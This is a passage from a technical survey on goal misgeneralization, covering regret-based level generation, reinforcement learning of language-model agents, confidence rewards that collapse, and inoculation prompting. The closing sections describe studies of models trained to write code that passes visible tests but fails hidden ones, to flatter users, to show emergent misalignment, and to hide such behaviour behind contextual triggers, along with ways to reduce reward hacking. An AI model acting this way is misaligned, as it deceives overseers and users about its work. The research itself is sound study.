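The proof uses a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in revealing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows that training could accept such a policy, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

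The second theorem covers every policy that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret:

$$\max_D G(\pi; D) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_D G(\pi'; D) + \varepsilon$$

Any such policy satisfies

$$J(\pi; D_{\text{test}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; D_{\text{test}}) - \varepsilon$$

for every test distribution over the same set of levels. If the policy can observe which level it is in, one policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that cannot lose more than ε on any distribution, including the test.

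Suppose 10 of 1,000 training levels have the cheese away from the corner, and reaching it earns 1 with no discounting.

| Policy | Average training return | Worst-case regret | Return when the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary training can end with either policy if it stops within 0.01 of the best average. An adversary would train the first policy on the ten revealing levels until that policy learned to go to the cheese.

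Choosing levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret does not work, because some levels have no path to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that an adversary that chose levels this way filled about 80% of its collection with unsolvable levels for most training mixtures. These levels have a regret of 0, so selecting for high regret does not favour them.

#### Results in three small worlds

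Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds and varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| World | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

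One study compared ordinary training with two methods that keep a collection of high-regret levels. Prioritised level replay can reuse only levels it has already sampled, while ACCEL also makes edited copies of them. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of training levels distinguished it from other goals that fit the reward, and some did with fewer. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

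The methods need the best possible return on a level to calculate regret. With exact values from a program that solved each level, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds, even when only 0.001% of levels were revealing. A designer usually has to estimate this value, for instance from the highest return so far on that level. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the revealing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret and passed over the levels the agent most needed to train on.

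*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also reports that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in large environments. The paper's new estimate outperformed the earlier ones and might help in cases like Keys and Chests.

The second theorem also gives a weaker guarantee when the policy cannot observe everything relevant. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. No policy can keep its worst-case regret below 0.5 in those levels, so a policy that minimises worst-case regret may also have regret as high as 0.5 in levels where the cheese is visible. Removing information from an observation can therefore undermine minimax regret training, even if it helps against other spurious features.

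### Choosing levels, rewards and observations

A designer who knows the likely wrong goal can set up training so that pursuing it earns a different reward from pursuing the intended one. If the cheese is always on the dish, the designer has to change the levels as well as the reward function, because no path reaches the cheese or the dish alone. The levels may not need to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

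Another option is to add an object that shares the misleading feature but earns nothing. In Brown and Young's model, suppose an agent trains on a red cross with a red ring also in the maze. If it currently reaches the cross in 50% of episodes, the ring in 40% and neither in 10%, the pushes on the three features are in the following proportions, before S adjusts them:

$$\text{cross}: 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 \qquad \text{ring}: -0.4 \qquad \text{red}: 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$$

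Red gains little because it no longer distinguishes the goal. The full model predicted the behaviour of agents trained with such extra objects about as well as it predicted the behaviour of other agents, even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained without the extra objects.

Making the intended goal easier to see may help when new levels are not available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied only the dish channels, but their experiment suggests that extra channels for the cheese would favour the cheese. Including the goal in the image is not enough by itself. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained two networks to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask an expert for help when the coin had been moved. A network that received the image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it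 was absent. A network that received only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% and 13.4% of steps respectively, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, but using the coin would have helped the second network if it could have detected it.

The designer can also hide the wrong goal from the policy, as the rotated view in Simple Zelda kept the policy from learning to go left on the map. In Cheese on a Dish, the designer could leave the dish out of the observation. But the keys in Keys and Chests have to stay visible, because the agent needs them to open the chests. A small penalty for each key would not help much as long as every key in training opens a chest whose reward is larger than the penalty. The agent needs training levels with more keys than chests to learn when to stop collecting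 keys.

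## Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It becomes an agent when a program gives it a description of a situation and carries out the command the model writes in reply. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fits the MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The reward is usually zero until the end, when a program checks the outcome, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests.

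Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task, the algorithm samples a group of attempts and gives every token in attempt i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's total reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts earn 10 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

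### Why new problems are a weak test

Such models are usually tested on new problems from the same benchmark they were trained on. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this test reveals by comparing two copies of a model on a benchmark's test problems, one trained on the benchmark's training problems and the other directly on the test problems.

Reinforcement learning produced almost the same score whether the model trained on the training problems or the test problems. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters started at 68.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and reached 74.0% in both cases. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written answers, produced scores of 42.0% after training on the training problems and 64.2% after training on the test problems.

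Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks no longer measure generalisation well. The results may also mean that models trained by reinforcement learning from outcome checks memorise very little, since a tenth of the training problems was enough to reach 73.6%. Either way, the test does not measure performance on tasks of a different kind.

### Training in one text world and testing in others

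Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested agents based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four text-only environments. In WebShop, the agent finds and buys a product that matches a request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target on a small grid. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in SciWorld, it carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its success rate there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. They made the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the second with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and some of the first checkpoint's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO in one environment for 150 steps and tested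 it in the others, using three seeds.

Training raised the success rate in the training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points but usually lowered it elsewhere. The size of the drop depended on the training environment. The last column below is the original total of the success rates in the three other environments minus their total at the second checkpoint.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Success lost elsewhere |
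|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 9% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 26% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 29% |

Training in SciWorld and Sokoban, the two environments with both long descriptions and long attempts, harmed performance in other environments the least. Realism does not explain this pattern, since Sokoban is the most abstract of the four. Agents also learned less in SciWorld during the 150 steps, which might have protected their other skills. But after longer training raised scores by 42 points in SciWorld and 68 in Sokoban, the losses elsewhere were still only 16% and 18%. Four environments are too few to establish which property matters, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative.

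### Adding irrelevant text

Planning difficulty is hard to change without changing the task, but a designer can easily make the descriptions longer. Liu and colleagues replace the state's text s with

$$s' = \text{Augment}(s, \delta, \epsilon)$$

where δ is text that has no bearing on the goal and ε is the amount to add. The environment still uses the original state to work out rewards and what happens next.

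In ALFWorld, the procedure is as follows:

1. With probability 0.5, select the whole trajectory for augmentation.
2. At each step of a selected trajectory, generate ⌊ε/12⌋ sentences, on the assumption that each has about 12 tokens. With ε at 120, this gives ten sentences.
3. In each sentence, describe an invented object, such as a cracked bowl, with a number that no real object in the room has.
4. Insert the sentences at random places in the description.

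The WebShop version adds advertisements and irrelevant product details, and the Sokoban version adds objects in places the player cannot reach. Adding too little text has no noticeable effect, and adding too much makes the task hard to learn. Liu and colleagues suggest increasing ε until success in the training environment starts to drop significantly, a method that requires no information about the test environments.

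The table gives the agent's success rate in the environments it did not train in, first without the added text and then with it.

| Starting checkpoint | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | – |
| First | ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| First | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
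| First | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
| Second | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Second | ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| Second | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| Second | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

The relative gain from the added text is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_e \left(G_{\text{with}}(e) - G_{\text{without}}(e)\right)}{\sum_e G_{\text{without}}(e)}$$

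where G(e) is the success rate in test environment e. For the first checkpoint trained in ALFWorld, the total rises from 29.2 to 35.0, a gain of 20%. The gains for WebShop and Sokoban are 22% and 30%. The paper states 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5% for these three cases, which do not follow from its own success rates and formula. Its figures for the second checkpoint, 7.0%, 33.4% and 5.7%, do.

The added text improved 11 of the 15 scores, but 14 were still below the starting checkpoint's. Average success on unfamiliar tasks fell from 23.2% to 16.4% after ordinary training and to 19.2% with the added text, which therefore prevented about two fifths of the loss. Adding the text changed success in the training environment by at most four points, so the agents did not keep their other skills simply by learning less.

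Much of this benefit may come from reduced forgetting. The first checkpoint had been trained in WebShop, and the second had been trained on examples from every environment except Sokoban. In those familiar environments, the added text raised average success from 18.7% to 22.6%. In environments new to the checkpoint, it raised the average only from 12.8% to 14.0%, with four scores rising and two falling.

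The earlier advice to show a policy less is harder to follow here than in Karel, where the designer could give the robot the same four perceptions on every grid. An agent in unknown text environments must read whatever they produce, so it needs to learn to ignore irrelevant text. The invented objects play the same role as the random photographs in image augmentation. They also make descriptions both longer and more varied, so the experiment does not show that length itself helps.

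#### Text that the model writes for itself

An agent's reasoning also becomes part of its input, because each token it writes is added to the state. When Liu and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in training and testing, the second checkpoint trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 1.0% of WebShop tasks, down from 30.5% with reasoning. Reasoning helped in most of the other comparisons, though agents trained in WebShop did better in Sokoban without it. Reasoning did not always help in the training environment. The first checkpoint reached 73% in ALFWorld with reasoning and 77% without, so a designer who looked only at training success might have turned reasoning off.

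### Confidence as a reward

An outcome check needs correct answers or test cases, which are expensive to produce. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the check with a measure of the model's own confidence. This intrinsic reward works in the opposite direction to an exploration bonus because it favours text that is predictable to the model.

Their measure, self-certainty, compares the model's probabilities for each next token with a uniform distribution U, which gives every token in the vocabulary V the same probability. For a question q and an output o, it is

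$$u(q, o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \text{KL}\left(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\right) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j \in V}\log\left(|V|\; p(j \mid q, o_{<i})\right)$$

Here $o_{<i}$ is the output before token i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a score of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The method, Intuitor, uses this score as the reward in GRPO. It also keeps a penalty, weighted at 0.005, for moving too far from the original model.

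Zhao and colleagues trained models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, then tested them on writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and on predicting what programs output (CRUXEval). Each cell gives the accuracy of the original model, the model trained with answer checks, and the model trained with confidence rewards, in that order.

| Model | Writing programs | Predicting outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3% / 8.5% / 15.3% | 23.6% / 34.1% / 41.6% |
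| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6% / 20.0% / 19.0% | 17.8% / 53.8% / 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0% / 29.6% / 30.0% | 49.1% / 52.0% / 56.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% / 12.7% / 13.4% | 26.5% / 26.6% / 29.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.3% / 2.8% / 2.8% | 23.8% / 21.8% / 21.5% |

The paper's headline result is that the confidence reward improved the 3B model's score at writing programs by 65% in relative terms, while answer checks produced no improvement. On mathematics, the confidence reward did slightly worse, at 61.2% against 63.6%. In the larger Qwen models, it had no advantage at writing programs but kept one of about four points at predicting outputs. Training on mathematics still helped these models with code, but the confidence reward no longer clearly helped more than answer checks.

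The 3B result also depended on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With no penalty, accuracy at writing programs was 8.1%, below the original model's 9.3%. It was 9.0% with a penalty weight of 0.0001 and 13.0% with 0.01. Accuracy on mathematics barely changed, so a designer who tuned the weight on mathematics alone could easily have lost the transfer to programming.

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the expected format. The original 7B model wrote correct programs less often than the 3B one, which is hard to explain by a difference in programming ability. The smallest model tested, with 1.5B parameters, initially responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Its score on writing programs rose from 0% to 9.9%.

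When Zhao and colleagues scaled up the method with its original settings, the 7B model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, and this got worse with training. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample 16 answers per problem instead of seven.

### When confidence rewards collapse

A model can raise its confidence without becoming more accurate. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse this using majority voting, a related reward that gives 1 to each answer that agrees with the most common answer in the group. Let p be the probability of that answer and β the weight of the penalty for changing the model. The best policy under this reward gives the answer a new probability of

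$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If β is 1 and p starts at 0.40, repeating this step raises p to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. The same happens whether the answer is right or wrong, because the formula does not include correctness. In actual training, each update covers only part of this step. He et al. prove that the probability of the most common answer converges to 1 if that answer never changes and its probability keeps rising.

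Their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems show the consequences. At first, majority voting worked as well as training with correct answers. Later, the voting reward continued to rise while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards led to different failures:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers too short, because each additional token lowers the product of the probabilities.
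- Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly than the others.

Zhao and colleagues had reported that self-certainty resists such exploitation if it comes from the current model instead of a frozen copy. The two findings may be compatible. With 128 problems per update, one pass through the MATH training set takes only about 59 updates, so the earlier experiments may have ended before the decline began.

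Collapse also depends on the model, and a larger model is not necessarily less prone to it. In a comparison of four models with 1.5B to 8B parameters, the reward for the original Llama 3.1 8B stopped matching correctness by step 40, while the reward for a 1.5B Qwen model already trained on reasoning examples remained over 80% accurate throughout.

Small training sets prevented collapse. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those with 512 or more did not. Training on 32 problems improved scores on two other mathematics tests, even when the model's most common answer was wrong for nearly all 32. He et al. suggest that a model trained on so few problems becomes more confident about them without changing much overall.

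In another experiment, the model trained on single problems that it usually got wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because the model had already learned to answer the same two problems correctly when it trained on them directly with a confidence reward. Greater confidence was therefore likely to help on those problems.

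Confidence is even less suitable as a reward when a task has no single correct answer. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that rewarding confidence pushes models towards common, formulaic text, which is a problem for creative writing.

#### Adding novelty

To counteract collapse, EVOL-RL combines majority voting with a reward for novelty in meaning, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). The vote still determines which answer to favour, so the novelty reward cannot correct a mistake that the majority shares.

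A model can also search for informative problems to train on. R-Zero uses one model to write problems and another to solve them. The problem-writing model receives the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and loses reward for repeating itself. The 50% target suits GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. But R-Zero has no outside check on the answers, so the solver still learns from majority votes.

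### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed examples or rewards as they are and changes the prompt. During training, the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour or presents it as permitted. The designer removes that instruction at test time. The method thus deliberately creates a difference between training and test observations, whereas the other methods try to make such differences harmless.

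*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique it is named after on four sets of examples that teach a useful skill together with a bad habit. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training examples | Effect of the inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Code that passes the visible test but fails hidden ones | Two of four prompts led to more correct code than the original model wrote |
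| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews in which those mentioning ambiance always score higher | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to this pattern |
| Gemma 2B | Mathematics answers that praise a user who is always right | Most prompts stating that the user is right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Qwen2 7B | Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Four of five prompts reduced harassment |

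The restaurant reviews directly test whether the model relies on a spurious feature. In training, reviews that mention ambiance always have a score of 3 or 4, and the rest have 0 to 2. The test data reverse this relationship. The inoculation prompt describes the training pattern, for instance that reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores. The model can then follow the instruction during training without learning the pattern as a general rule.

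Small changes in wording mattered. Asking the Gemma model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than asking it to "respond" that way. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompts that most strongly bring out the bad behaviour in the model before it is trained. In four cases, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with its effectiveness at 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for the Qwen2 model trained on code, because none of the prompts made it cheat before training.

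#### From small models to GPT-4.1

In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on GPT-4.1, a large commercial model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English but often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

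They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility towards humans. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the general misbehaviour in three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The reduction also appeared in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, so inoculation has worked in much larger models than the ones Wichers and colleagues used.

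Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. In a simplified model with a single adjustable score for speaking Spanish, one Spanish example gives that score a push of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to Spanish. If the prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, it reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, leaving little pressure to speak Spanish everywhere.

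Alternatively, the model may learn the behaviour fully but tie it to the training prompt, so that the behaviour seems to disappear when the prompt is removed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because unrelated prompts worked much less well in both studies. But Tan and colleagues could still bring back general misalignment with a test prompt that only mentioned writing code. According to the full title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide such behaviour "behind contextual triggers". A designer should therefore test an inoculated model with many prompts, including ones that resemble the training prompt.

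*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes leaving the inoculation prompt off a small set of clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. This reduced leakage and preserved more of the wanted behaviour, but the model still misbehaved when asked to.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in its tests on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour before training, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings, which asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor", worked better. If prompts that fail to bring out a behaviour also inoculate poorly against it, a model's existing safety training could make the method harder to use.

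#### Using it with rewards

In reinforcement learning, an inoculation prompt can change which behaviour the agent tries. If the prompt permits cheating, the agent may cheat more often and earn more reward for it. Wichers and colleagues propose letting the agent act under the ordinary prompt and adding the inoculation only when updating the model. The agent's token probabilities then differ between the two prompts, which creates the same kind of mismatch as augmenting images after a PPO agent has acted on them.

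Both 2025 papers on inoculation cite concurrent experiments by Azarbal and colleagues that changed prompts in this way during reinforcement learning. According to Tan and colleagues, the experiments showed that these changes can reduce specification gaming (reward hacking).
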